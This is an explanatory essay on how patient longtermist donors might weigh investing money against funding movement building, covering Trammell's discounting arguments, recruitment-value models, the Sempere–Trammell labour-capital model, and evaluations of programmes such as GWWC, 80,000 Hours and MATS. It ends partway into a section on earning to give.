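# Saving money or building a movement: how patient longtermist donors should invest

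## The patient donor's choice and the case for saving money

Patient philanthropy is the practice of building up resources now to do more good with them later, possibly centuries later. A donor with $1 million can broadly do three things with it. The donor can fund direct work, meaning spending or labour that does good now, such as handing out bed nets or lobbying for arms control. The donor can invest the money and give away a larger sum in a later decade. Or the donor can fund movement building, which brings in other people who will give money or labour to the same aims. Saving and movement building both give up some good now for more resources later, so they compete with each other as well as with direct work.

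A patient philanthropist is a donor who does not value a benefit less merely because it comes later. The opposite attitude, which economists call pure time preference, is to care less about future wellbeing simply because it is in the future, apart from any risk or growth in wealth. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, mostly reject pure time preference, so the question of when to give matters most to them.

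The economist Philip Trammell did the most to develop this view, as a graduate student at Oxford and a researcher at its Global Priorities Institute. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their donations and careers, had already debated "giving now or later" in blog posts around 2015. Trammell recalled in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*, a long interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that most of those posts dealt with global poverty and looked about a decade ahead. People working on each cause also had their own reason to hurry. Some thought that cheap ways of helping the poor would soon run out as the poor got richer, others that lab-grown meat was about to change farming, and others that a catastrophe might arrive within decades. Trammell found it "a little suspicious"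 that so many different camps had reached the same answer. Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, is his fullest treatment of the question and concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

### Why waiting pays

Suppose an investor can turn a dollar today into $1.07 next year, after inflation, so her rate of return, r, is 7%. If she is content with how much she saves, a dollar now and $1.07 next year must be worth the same to her. Part of the 7% compensates for her expecting to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will do less for her. The rest compensates for her impatience, since she cares less about her wellbeing next year than now, and perhaps less still about her grandchildren's.

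In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, Trammell (2018) assumes for illustration that 2 points of a 7% annual return come from investors' impatience, or rate of pure time preference (RPTP). The cost of producing a unit of welfare then rises by only 5% a year while the money grows by 7%. A donor who does not share the investors' impatience can do about 2% more good by waiting a year, and then faces the same choice again. Land prices show the same gap. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of buying the land outright, so someone who buys a plot and leases it out for a century pays only about a tenth of the price for all use of the land after that.

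Trammell grants that giving now can be better than giving in a few years if the cost of doing good is rising much faster than 5% a year. The usual example is helping people in poor countries that are catching up with rich ones. But no country can outgrow the rest of the world forever. The donor can also fall back on giving the money to ordinary investors, and in the long run the cost of doing good in the best way cannot rise faster than the cost of doing it in this mediocre way.

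To test how far this point holds, he worked out a deliberately unfavourable case. Money that earns 4.4% a year, well below the roughly 7% that US shares have averaged over the past century, grows about 165,000-fold in 279 years. People whose incomes grow at 2% a year become about 250 times richer over the same period. He calculated that giving the fund to typical rich-world investors of the 24th century would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He does not recommend doing this, and uses the example only to put a limit on how long catch-up growth can defeat the case for waiting.

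How much the 250-fold enrichment matters depends on η, which measures how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as spending rises. At η = 1, the logarithmic case, a dollar does 1/250 as much good for someone 250 times richer. The fund then does about 660 times as much good as the original sum would do for a typical investor today, but a dollar does more for the poorest people alive than for such an investor, and the margin has to cover that difference. At η = 2, a dollar does only 1/62,500 as much good, and the margin shrinks to less than threefold. It disappears when η is above about 2.2. In general, the cost of doing good rises at η times the growth rate g, so waiting does more good when the rate of return r is greater than ηg. Trammell expects this to hold because of the textbook Ramsey formula, in which r equals people's pure time preference plus ηg. Under that formula, r exceeds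 ηg as long as people are impatient, whatever the value of η.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people really are impatient in this sense. When a reader pointed out that financial advisers never ask clients for their rate of pure time preference, Trammell replied that his argument was most likely to fail here, because some economists think that what looks like impatience is mostly uncertainty about whether future payoffs will arrive. He thought the evidence, on balance, favoured real impatience. The 279-year comparison also assumes that money keeps adding to welfare at incomes nobody has yet had, and that the badly off deserve priority only because they are easier to help.

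### How much to spend each year

Patient donors still have reasons to discount the future. *Should patient philanthropists invest differently* lists some: extinction or economic collapse could make the money useless, someone could seize it, or later generations could spend it on things the donor never wanted (value drift). The philanthropic discount rate, δ, is any pure time preference plus the yearly chance that saved resources become useless to the donor's aims in one of these ways. If δ is larger than the impatience built into the interest rate, the yearly gain from waiting disappears. Whether to save therefore depends heavily on estimates of value drift and forecasts about AI.

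With r, η and δ in hand, there is an exact rule for a donor who can only spend or save. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces the result to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and credits this form of it to Trammell. A dollar held for t years grows by a factor of e^(rt), and the chance that it is still of use is e^(−δt). Spent in a year when total spending is c, it does good in proportion to c^(−η). Under the best plan no dollar would do more good in a different year, so the product of the three has to stay constant, and that happens only if spending grows each year at the rate

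(r − δ)/η.

The size of the budget then fixes the share of assets to spend each year:

(rη − r + δ)/η.

If r = 5%, δ = 1% and η = 1, the donor spends 1% of the fund each year and spending grows by 4% a year. If η = 2, the donor spends 3% and spending grows by 2%, because steeper diminishing returns favour spreading the money more evenly between a poorer present and a richer future. If η = 0.5, the calculated share is negative, a sign that no best plan exists because waiting longer is always better. Trammell addressed a similar paradox in 2018, "invest forever and never give", and answered that the chance to invest on such terms must end some day, because the fund faces seizure, good investments run out, or the world is about to end.

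When η = 1, the logarithmic case, the interest rate drops out of the formula and the share is δ. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also leaves the future better funded, and these effects cancel. Trammell therefore gave Wiblin and colleagues the rule of thumb that if impact is roughly logarithmic in spending and the present is a typical time, patient donors as a group should spend a share δ of their assets each year, or 1% if δ is 1%. Assets here include the present value of future income, so a young donor with small savings and a large future salary might reasonably give away much more than 1% of their bank balance.

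In the same interview, Trammell roughly estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets a year. Open Philanthropy, which then had around $10 billion, held most of the assets he was counting. By the rule of thumb, 5% is right only if δ is also 5%, which he thought was "quite high". He found the arguments that the present is unusually important somewhat persuasive, so he called the spending only a little too fast. He also thought the rate was close to right partly by accident, because Open Philanthropy wanted to spend faster and was still hiring the staff to do it.

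### Other people's money

The rule assumes, unrealistically, that the donor is the only funder or that all funders are equally patient. Dropping this assumption strengthens the case for saving. Imagine a patient donor with $1 million who cares about a line of research on which impatient donors are spending $99 million, most of it in the early years. An extra dollar now would add to already heavy spending, while an extra dollar in forty years may go to a field with almost no other funding, so the patient donor should spend nothing now rather than 1% a year. Trammell found that a patient funder in this position often does best to invest everything until rich enough to subsidise future spending by the others. The relative gain from doing this increases as the patient funder's share of total funding shrinks, and grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

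If other funders see a fund building up for the 2060s, though, they have less reason to leave money for that decade themselves and may spend faster. Part of what the patient donor saves would then replace what the other funders would have saved, so each dollar saved would add less than a dollar to the money available in the future. This offset stops once they have no savings left to run down.

### Learning, timing and the option to wait

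In 2018 Trammell thought the interest-rate argument for saving mattered less than the chance to learn more before giving. He believed nobody could forecast the long-run effects of charity well enough to know whether it did more good than harm. A donor two hundred years ago could not have paid for malaria nets, or known why they work. Development economics is a few decades old, and many effective altruists who gave to global health ten years before the 2020 interview had since moved to reducing the risk of human extinction. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, countered that a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s might well have chosen to work on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox, and that both look like good choices in hindsight. Trammell agreed that the evidence was ambiguous.

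Trammell also expects better moments to come along. The best opportunity to influence the future is unlikely to fall in whichever year a donor happens to be alive, and a donor with savings can spend when it arrives. Even if this is the most important century, the case for spending now requires this year or decade to stand out within it. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if the next 400 years were all equally critical, he would invest now and spend in something like year 350. He also argues that interest rates ought to rise when everyone can see a danger coming, which would compensate those who wait. This argument is weaker than it sounds because it depends on investors recognizing the danger. Rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis, which Trammell attributes to people not knowing how great the risk was.

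Uncertainty about returns also strengthens the case for saving. A certain return of 5% a year multiplies money about 130 times in a century. An even chance of earning either 0% or 10% each year for the whole century multiplies it nearly 6,900 times on average, because the 10% return compounds. Lempel objected that the extra dollars arrive when the fund is rich and needs them least, and a high η would substantially reduce the gain.

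Saving is also easier to undo than giving. A donor who invests this year can still spend everything next year, whereas money spent on a failed grant can't be recovered. This argument is much weaker for a trust whose terms bind it for centuries than for savings the donor controls.

### Could the recipients invest it themselves?

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, published in December 2025, Bouchard attacked the central argument for patient philanthropy. If poor people received $10 billion today and put it in an index fund returning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in a century. If a foundation invested the money the same way and then gave it to them, they would end up with the same sum but would have had no control over it in the meantime. And if they would rather spend the money on food and medicine, that is probably because spending it helps them more. Bouchard asks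 whether they would agree to a foundation taking half their income and investing it on their behalf for twenty years.

Trammell replied in the comments that he had already answered this argument. He assumes that recipients, like everyone else, favour the present over the future and themselves over their descendants, so they would save too little. A donor who cares equally about present and later generations should therefore be more patient than the recipients would be. The disagreement is partly moral, since Bouchard gives great weight to the autonomy of people alive now, while Trammell counts the interests of their great-grandchildren, who have no say in what their ancestors spend. Trammell's argument is stronger for a patient donor, because the index-fund comparison works only if the recipients would in fact hold the money for a hundred years.

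Bouchard's other argument is stronger. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs $5,500 or less, so $10 billion saves at least 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries are as rich in 2126 as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save about 1.16 million people, or 36% fewer. Trammell replied that he had never claimed a hundred years in particular was the right wait, only that some later date would probably be better. The arithmetic supports him if the fund survives. On Bouchard's figures, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year while the poorest countries catch up. If that rate then slowed to the 5% in Trammell's 2018 example and the fund kept earning 7%, after roughly another 24 years the fund could save as many lives as the $10 billion would today. Bouchard doubts that the fund would last,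 and puts the chance at close to 100% that governments would outlaw foundations growing on this scale.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, put the idea into practice in November 2021 by launching the small Patient Philanthropy Fund as a special trust in the United Kingdom, with Trammell on its five-person management committee. The fund holds a global share index fund and is meant to make large grants only in an extraordinary emergency or opportunity. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) reports that by November 2024 donors had put in £1.52 million and the fund was worth about £1.99 million ($2.58 million), a gain of about 30% since the first investment in February 2022. This good return came from the stock market, and three years of results are little guide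 to the next hundred years.

The committee had found no occasion for a large grant but had made three small ones, mainly to build a track record: $2,000 for an analysis of nuclear security funding, $2,000 to a fund that works on catastrophic risks, and $2,600 to a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The last grant was about 0.1% of the fund, a tenth of the amount given by the rule of thumb at a δ of 1%, though it fits Trammell's advice to a small patient funder surrounded by larger impatient ones. Giving What We Can still accepts donations for the fund through its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page but no longer recommends it, because the organisation now relies only on evaluators it has investigated. Founders Pledge plans to turn the fund into an independent charity once it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it holds at least $10 million by then.

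## The case for investing in people instead

A young movement can grow faster than an investment fund because its recruits can recruit others. Suppose each member of a group of 1,000 recruits one person every five years, and 5% of members leave each year. The group then grows by 15% a year and has about 16,000 members after twenty years. Money invested at 5% a year would grow to about 2.7 times its original value in that time.

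The argument also applies to a single career. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) compares doing a little more direct work with spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life. Persuading the friend would almost double what the first person's career achieves. Bergal makes grants to bring people into AI safety at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

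### People whom later money can't win over

Bergal (2020) argued in *Movement building and investing to give later* that patient donors can't win over everyone by investing now and spending more on recruitment in thirty years. Some people come round to an idea slowly, because others around them already hold it, and money can't replace that process. Bergal knew of no good way to turn leading politicians into longtermists by spending money. If longtermism became a large social movement, though, the children of its members might one day become leading politicians themselves.

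Bergal built a simple simulation in which the aim is to have as many longtermists as possible at some critical date. It starts with some longtermists and some "susceptible" people, who are open to longtermism but have not adopted it. Each year the number of susceptible people rises in proportion to the number of longtermists. The movement also receives a fixed income, which it can invest or spend on converting susceptible people at a constant cost per person. It cannot convert more people than are susceptible at the time.

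That limit can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 longtermists together make ten more people susceptible each year, starting from none. If the movement saves all its money for twenty years, 200 people will be susceptible at the end, so it can have at most 300 longtermists, however rich it is. If it instead converts each year's new people straight away, they influence others too, and the total grows by 10% a year to about 670.

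But in the same model, saving is often the better choice. Converting someone costs the same in every year, while invested money grows, so when money is scarcer than susceptible people, the movement can convert more of them by waiting until just before the critical date. In Bergal's first version, the movement had to either spend or invest the whole of each year's income, and the best plan alternated between the two. Michael Dickens, who commented on the post, thought this alternation approximated spending a fixed share every year, and wrote a version that allowed a fixed share. He also found an error in the code that counted the existing balance twice when adding investment returns. Bergal adopted his version, in which it is still often best to invest a large fraction of the money.

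The case for spending early depends on assuming that only longtermists make other people susceptible, but in practice events do too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of that field's growth since 2017 to interest aroused by large language models, and much of it to recruitment and training. Donors lose less by waiting if events will help persuade people. Trammell told Bergal that the simulation showed the general point, but that control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, would be a better tool. He later built a fuller model of money and labour with Nuño Sempere.

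### How one recruit can be worth decades of work

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, had already tried to estimate the value of recruitment in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015). The paper places everyone on two scales. Awareness is how much they know about a movement, and inclination is how favourably they see it, or would see it if they knew more. People who are high on both make up the movement. Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, mainly raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people and mainly improves inclination.

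The value of an extra recruit depends on where the movement is heading. It may stop growing once it has enough people for the work, which Cotton-Barratt calls saturation, or almost everyone may come to agree with it. In either case recruitment doesn't change the movement's final size, only how soon it gets there. The gain in direct work is

(eventual size − current size) × time saved.

If a movement of 10,000 people is growing by ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000, ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day. That adds 90,000 days of work, or about 250 years of one person's time. Each recruit is therefore worth about 25 years of direct work, most of it done by other people who join sooner. If the movement will reach only 20,000 people, a recruit is worth 2.5 years, and if it will reach ten million, 2,500 years. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the movement's eventual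 size, which nobody can forecast with much confidence. Adding ten members doesn't advance everyone else's awareness by a full day, so Cotton-Barratt thought the method was likely to overestimate the value, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

Recruitment can also do harm. A movement may end in lasting controversy, with almost everyone aware of it and only some in favour, or it may collapse because opinion turns against it. Suppose the movement of 10,000 is heading for a million members, and a provocative campaign brings in 300 people but puts off 1% of potential supporters. At today's size that 1% is 100 people, but eventually it is 10,000. By twenty years after growth stops, the campaign will have lost the movement more than twice as much work as it added. Cotton-Barratt concluded that effective altruists should generally prefer advocacy to publicity. In a 2017 foreword he added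 that large groups are hard to coordinate, so doubling a movement's size might do much less than double its value, and the best community for some problems might be quite small.

### When giving money away is investing

After Trammell made the case for patience, Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020). He accepted that the argument favours investing, but pointed out that investing need not mean buying shares. Most longtermist giving pays for things like research, career development, books and community building, which donors hope will bring in more money, people or influence later. He thought that over the previous twenty years longtermism had gathered resources much faster than the stock market had grown. He also guessed that only a small part of its influence in 2070 would come from financial investments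 made since 2020. He therefore leaned towards giving now, though not confidently, and was slightly more sympathetic to saving by people who expected a crisis within decades.

The record of those twenty years is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the movement's average return came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, and the next dollar spent on recruitment may achieve far less than that average. Longtermism is also a movement that people discuss because it grew, and a fair average would include movements that didn't.

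Max Daniel, replying to Cotton-Barratt, considered a more basic objection. No movement can outgrow the world economy forever, so recruiting now may only bring forward a period of fast growth that could just as well come later. Suppose a movement can grow by 20% a year for any twenty years it chooses, and earns 5% a year the rest of the time. After a century it has about 1,900 times its original resources whether the fast growth came first or last. Daniel answered that a patient donor loses nothing by recruiting first, as long as the recruits later invest as the donor would have done. Recruiting first also leaves the movement richer in the meantime, with 166 times its original resources after fifty years, against 11 times if it is still waiting to recruit.

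The condition about what recruits do later is hard to meet. Someone who receives a cash transfer may earn a high return on it at first, but the money soon passes to roof sellers and toolmakers who don't share the donor's aims. Daniel thought some recruits would also be less valuable than money, including AI safety researchers who would never switch causes and longtermists who would refuse to save for centuries. Bergal replied that people were more flexible than money over short periods, because they could earn or do direct work, and longtermists were having trouble turning money into work at the time.

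### Trammell's two conditions

Trammell had told Wiblin and colleagues that he counted fundraising and some kinds of movement building as investment. His first condition was that recruits must be willing to reinvest. Otherwise, a donor might spend everything on finding passionate supporters of a cause who then spend all their own money on it the next year. He therefore preferred long conversations with a few wealthy donors about when to give, as well as where, over mass outreach. His example was Natalie Cargill's work at the organisation Effective Giving.

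Trammell also insisted on subtracting the good that recruits would have done anyway. Investors in shares generally help to create new resources, such as factories, whereas fundraisers divert resources from other uses. If $100 spent on recruitment brings in $150 next year, but a third of that money would have done equal good anyway, the real gain is $100 and the return is zero. Recruitment would match a 7% return on shares only if no more than about 29% of the $150 would have done equal good anyway. Trammell suspected that people often overestimate the return on recruitment, because the easiest people to recruit are those already inclined to help, though he had not worked through detailed figures.

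Wiblin worried that a movement whose members only recruited more members would turn into something like a Ponzi scheme. Trammell replied that the recruiting would end. Once a movement is large, growing its assets by another 7% adds much less than 7% to the good it can do, so it becomes better to start spending. He said the movement might look like a Ponzi scheme for a while, but its reasoning would be public. Wiblin was still worried, saying that groups that put nearly all their resources into promoting themselves have usually been scams, and that people who never do direct work may not learn how.

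Trammell admitted that he should perhaps give this more weight, and even on his own terms there is a good reason to, because direct work attracts recruits. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that it demonstrates commitment and shows there is something useful to do. A movement that stopped doing direct work would probably grow more slowly, so a donor who cares only about growth should still pay for some of it.

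### What a recruit is worth

A patient donor should be willing to pay up to the present value of a recruit's future labour. Call the value of the first year's work c, and suppose it grows by γ a year as the recruit gains experience. The attrition rate, d, is the yearly share of members who leave, die or stop contributing, so the chance that a recruit is still contributing after t years is e^(−dt). Because the donor could have earned r by investing, a dollar's worth of work in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Adding up c × e^(γt) × e^(−dt) × e^(−rt) over all future years gives a break-even cost of

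c/(r − γ + d),

as long as r + d is greater than γ. To illustrate, if c = $50,000, r = 6%, γ = 3% and d = 5%, the donor should pay up to $625,000. These are round numbers, not estimates for a real movement. If the recruit would have done half as much good anyway, the limit falls to $312,500.

The formula leaves out the people whom the recruit later brings in. Suppose every 100 members recruit three more people a year between them at no cost, and the newcomers recruit at the same rate. This subtracts 3% from the denominator and raises the break-even cost to $1 million. With eight recruits a year, the denominator is zero and no price would be too high. That is a sign that growth can't continue at that pace forever, and that the compounding argument can justify almost any price if it ignores saturation.

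### What evaluations have found

Giving What We Can (GWWC) asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* estimates that the organisation caused $16 million in extra donations that year at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield 2025) put the figure at $6. The average new pledger will give about $100,000 over a lifetime, but GWWC credits itself with only $15,000 of this. *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work* explains that GWWC discounts for time, the effectiveness of the charities, and what people would have given anyway. These adjustments rest on surveys and modelling. The $7 is also an average over past spending, so the next dollar may raise less.

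Recruiting pledgers looks like an excellent investment, since an index fund returning 7% a year takes about 29 years to turn $1 into $7. The evaluation is good evidence that recruitment can raise a lot of money for direct work now, but much weaker evidence about whether it can build up resources for the 2060s. Pledgers promise to give to charities, not to save for later generations, and Trammell's requirement that recruits reinvest is mostly unmet.

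80,000 Hours, which cost about $10.4 million to run in 2024, tries to move people into careers addressing the world's most pressing problems. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports 491 searches for candidates on behalf of employers, and 24 known placements that those searches helped bring about. The organisation also spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorships. An internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting promising people cheaply enough, and the organisation cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Returns to recruitment evidently differ a lot between methods, and some methods stop being worthwhile at a fairly modest scale.

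80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports about 181 new placements through its job board, based on a survey of 91 employers. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come through the board. These figures don't show how many people would have found their jobs anyway, or whether the employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

There is even less evidence on AI safety training, although donors spend heavily on it. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly to bring people into AI safety. At the illustrative break-even cost of $625,000 per person, that sum would need to bring in 240 people who would not have joined anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 such programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part.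 The programmes that discussed what participants would have done otherwise had only asked the participants themselves.

MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, was one of the more transparent programmes. Its director, Ryan Kidd, cites a survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. In the survey that Thomas-Walters examined, 30% said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field by another route. Only 46% of alumni answered that survey. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, has the same weakness, since successful alumni were more likely to answer. Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to speed up talented people's entry into the field, and that Coefficient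 Giving has studied its effects in detail but has not published the results.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Bergal reports that 60% of them named a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient Giving among the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal acknowledges that the sample came partly from organisations that recruit people into this work, and that respondents knew which funder was asking. The survey also can't show how many people attended the same programmes and were unaffected.

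The size of the counterfactual effect can decide whether a programme is worth its cost. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of its more than 7,000 participants now work full time in the field. If the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join, they produced the equivalent of about 100 careers. Thomas-Walters reports that BlueDot has raised $35 million. Even if it had spent it all, each career would have cost $350,000, well below $625,000. If the effect were 5%, the cost could be as high as $700,000. The 10% is an assumption, and no published study shows which figure is closer.

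Thomas-Walters proposes a fairly cheap way to find out. Most applicants to these programmes are rejected, and the programmes already hold their application scores. Researchers could compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, and check eighteen months later who was working on AI safety. Each programme is small, so the programmes would probably need to pool their data. The comparison would not show whether a graduate had taken a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled.

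### Career capital

People can also invest in themselves by building career capital, which means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that let them do more good later. Patient people have more reason to do this because they give more weight to the later years of a career. Someone with forty working years ahead might spend the first five on training. If all years count equally, the training must make the remaining 35 years more than 14% more productive to be worthwhile. If work counts for 5% less with each year's delay, the training must raise productivity by about 34%.

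Trammell agreed with Wiblin that this argument is weaker than the one for saving money. A fund can wait 300 years for the right moment, but a person's skills die with them. Workers also can't save their hours for later as donors save money. Trammell thought patience might justify spending a few more years building skills at the start of a career. After that, the main question is whether a better time to act is likely to come before retirement, not whether this is the most important century.

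It is less clear which skills a patient person should build. General skills keep options open, but Trammell thought it could also make sense to prepare for a rare and critical moment, for example by learning how to write a constitution. Earning to give is flexible too, since money can pay for many kinds of work, though there may be no time in a crisis to find or train the right people. In 2020 effective altruists had plenty of money and too few people to use it well. Trammell expected that imbalance to pass and warned against choosing a career because of it, so he thought earning to give was probably better than it seemed at the time.

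Recruiting others can make it harder to build one's own career capital. 80,000 Hours strongly recommends jobs in AI safety recruitment and training, which offer contacts and entrepreneurial skills, but says that employers outside the field value this experience less than experience in research or policy. It also finds that people move from direct work into recruitment more easily than the reverse, so a young person unsure which to choose will usually keep more options open by starting with direct work.

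## A model that weighs money and people together

Trammell's spending rule applies to a movement that has only money. The break-even price of a recruit takes people into account, but it treats the value of their work as given, when that value depends on how much money they have to work with. In the summer of 2020 Nuño Sempere, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began building a model that includes both money and people, and Trammell mentored the project. By March 2021 Sempere had worked out much of the mathematics in an unfinished draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2021). Sempere and Trammell presented the results that November in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell 2021).

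### Two equations

The movement in the model has money and members. Direct work and recruitment each use both. For example, handing out malaria nets takes nets and people, and running a course takes rooms and teachers. Unspent money stays invested. In one version of the model, members can also earn to give, and the movement can hire outsiders at the wage its own members could earn. The other version allows neither. The best plan does the most good over all future years, after discounting later good at the rate δ and allowing for the diminishing returns that η measures.

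In simple form, the movement's money changes each year by

K′ = rK − D − M + wE

and its membership changes by

L′ = R(M, N) − dL.

K is the movement's money, which earns a return of r. D is the year's spending on direct work, and M is the year's spending on recruitment. E is the number of members earning to give, each of whom donates a wage of w. If the movement hires more outsiders than it has members earning to give, E is negative and the last term becomes a wage bill. L is the number of members, and d is their attrition rate. R is the number of people who join, which depends on M and on N, the number of members working as recruiters.

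Suppose a movement has $100 million and 800 members. Its investments return 6%, or $6 million, and 200 members who earn to give contribute $50,000 each, or $10 million in total. If it spends $4 million on direct work and $9 million on recruitment, it ends the year with $3 million more than it started with. If 5% of members leave and recruitment brings in 48 people, it ends the year with eight more members.

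### When to stop recruiting

Recruitment has diminishing returns, because the keenest people join first. Sempere's draft gives the example of a movement whose savings earn 6% a year while its first spending on recruitment earns 10%. The movement should keep spending on recruitment until the return on the last dollar falls to about 6%, and save the rest. The draft offers this only as a hypothesis about why its equations give the results they do, but as long as recruitment returns more than saving, the movement can gain by moving a dollar from savings to recruitment.

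To apply the principle, the movement has to know what a member is worth. If it can hire outsiders, each member saves it an outsider's wage, so a member is worth the break-even price, w/(r − γ + d), where γ is now the growth rate of wages. (The draft gives this as w/(δ + d), but its equations lead to the break-even formula.) With a wage of $50,000 and the earlier illustrative figures, a member is again worth $625,000.

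Suppose each recruit is worth $625,000 and the number of recruits rises with the square root of the money spent, so that $1 million a year brings in 16 people, $9 million brings in 48 and $25 million brings in 80. A movement spending $9 million should spend more, because one more recruit would cost only about $375,000. It should stop at $25 million, where one more recruit costs the full $625,000. The 80 recruits are together worth $50 million, twice what they cost, but any further recruit would cost more than he or she is worth.

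Sempere proves in the draft that the ideal recruitment budget doesn't depend on the movement's starting wealth or size. By this calculation, a movement with $10 billion and one with $200 million should both spend $25 million a year on recruitment if they face the same wages, attrition and supply of recruits. A richer movement spends more on direct work, but that spending grows at the same rate as a poorer movement's.

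The result holds only if the movement can hire the people it needs in a labour market. If it can't, the value of another member depends on how much money the movement has but lacks the people to use. A richer movement should then pay more to recruit each member. This matters for fields like AI safety research, where money alone may not produce a good researcher at short notice.

A poor movement may also be unable to afford the ideal budget. A group with $5 million and twenty members can't spend $25 million in its first year, even though the recruits would be worth far more than they cost. If it could borrow the money, it should do so and repay the loan once it had grown. Few lenders would accept a social movement's future members as security, but Sempere suggests that some movements could arrange something close to this, for example by rewarding lenders with status or, like the Amish, by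 staking their reputation on repayment. Without a loan, the movement should spend almost everything it has on recruitment and grow quickly until returns fall. The draft concludes that keeping effective altruism small and weird, as some of its members wanted, might be a mistake.

A similar rule applies to dividing a recruitment budget between money and time. If the two contribute equally, the movement should spend as much money on recruitment as its recruiters could have earned elsewhere. A hundred recruiters who could each earn $50,000 a year should have $5 million a year to spend. As wages rise, the movement should spend more per recruiter, because replacing recruiters' time with money becomes more worthwhile.

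The same wages apply to direct work, and Sempere uses this to derive a check on a movement's plans. In the simplest case, money per direct worker should stay a fixed multiple of money per recruiter. If one of these amounts doubles over a decade while the other stays the same, the movement was misallocating its resources at the start or end of the decade. Passing the check doesn't show that a plan is good, since a movement could keep the ratio steady while spending far too much on everything.

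### Why a patient movement stops growing

Sempere and Trammell call a movement patient if

δ < r − γη.

A movement is patient if its spending would grow faster than wages under the (r − δ)/η rule for the growth of spending. Its money then buys more and more labour, and people become scarce relative to money. With r at 6%, γ at 3% and η at 1, a movement is patient if δ is below 3%. If η is 1.5, δ has to be below 1.5%, and if η is 2, no movement that faces any risk is patient. A donor can therefore reject pure time preference and still belong to a movement that is impatient in the model.

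In the long run, a patient movement's membership levels off, as do the shares of members doing direct work and recruitment, while its money keeps growing. Spending on both activities also keeps growing, but almost always at different rates, so one eventually takes nearly the whole budget. Which activity does so depends on where money can more easily replace people.

If money replaces people more easily in direct work than in recruitment, nearly all spending goes to direct work. If the reverse is true, the movement reaches what the paper calls a "Ponzi-esque" state, in which nearly all spending goes to recruiting people to do the work. Some members still do direct work, and spending on their work still rises, so this is less absurd than the scheme Wiblin worried about. But Trammell told him in 2020 that he expected a large movement to turn from recruiting to spending on its cause, whereas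 in the model recruitment can take a growing share of the budget forever.

These results describe the very long run, so they are a poor guide to what a movement should spend next year. If a movement spends equal amounts on the two activities today, and spending on one grows by 5% a year and on the other by 3%, the faster-growing one takes about 87% of the budget after a century and 98% after two.

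The levelling-off comes from assumptions about recruitment, as Sempere explained in a comment on *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*. A movement loses a fixed percentage of its members each year, so a larger movement loses more people. In the model, each added recruiter brings in fewer people than the last, and beyond a point money can't make up for a shortage of recruiters. Suppose recruiters with all the money they can use bring in ten times the square root of their number each year. A hundred recruiters find 100 people, but 10,000 find only 1,000. If 5% of members leave each year, a movement in which everyone recruits stops growing at 40,000 members, when 2,000 people join and 2,000 leave each year.

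Sempere called these diminishing returns "brutal" and said that evidence could overturn the assumption. A movement can grow without limit if spending more money always brings in more people, if every recruiter keeps finding one person a year however large the movement gets, or if the movement keeps a constant share of a human population that is spreading through space. In the March draft, where money could replace recruiters' time more easily, membership could keep growing as rising wages made each recruit worth more. A less severe limit on recruitment strengthens the case for recruiting rather than for earning to give.

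Another reader objected that the model lets members leave but ignores losses of money, which happen when rich donors lose interest or charities drift from their purpose. The reader guessed that if money and members left at the same rate, both might level off, and some members should keep earning to give forever. One of the authors replied that a steady loss of donors lowers r. The results for patient movements would still hold, but fewer movements would count as patient. With γ at 3% and η at 1, losing 2% of the movement's money each year cuts its effective return from 6% to 4%, so δ has to be below 1%, rather than 3%, for the movement to count as patient.

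### Trammell changes his mind about earning to give

In his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell defended earning to give. He thought effective altruists had moved too far from it after Open Philanthropy arrived with billions of dollars. His defence assumed that shortages of money and people would alternate, so a donor could invest and wait until money was scarce again.

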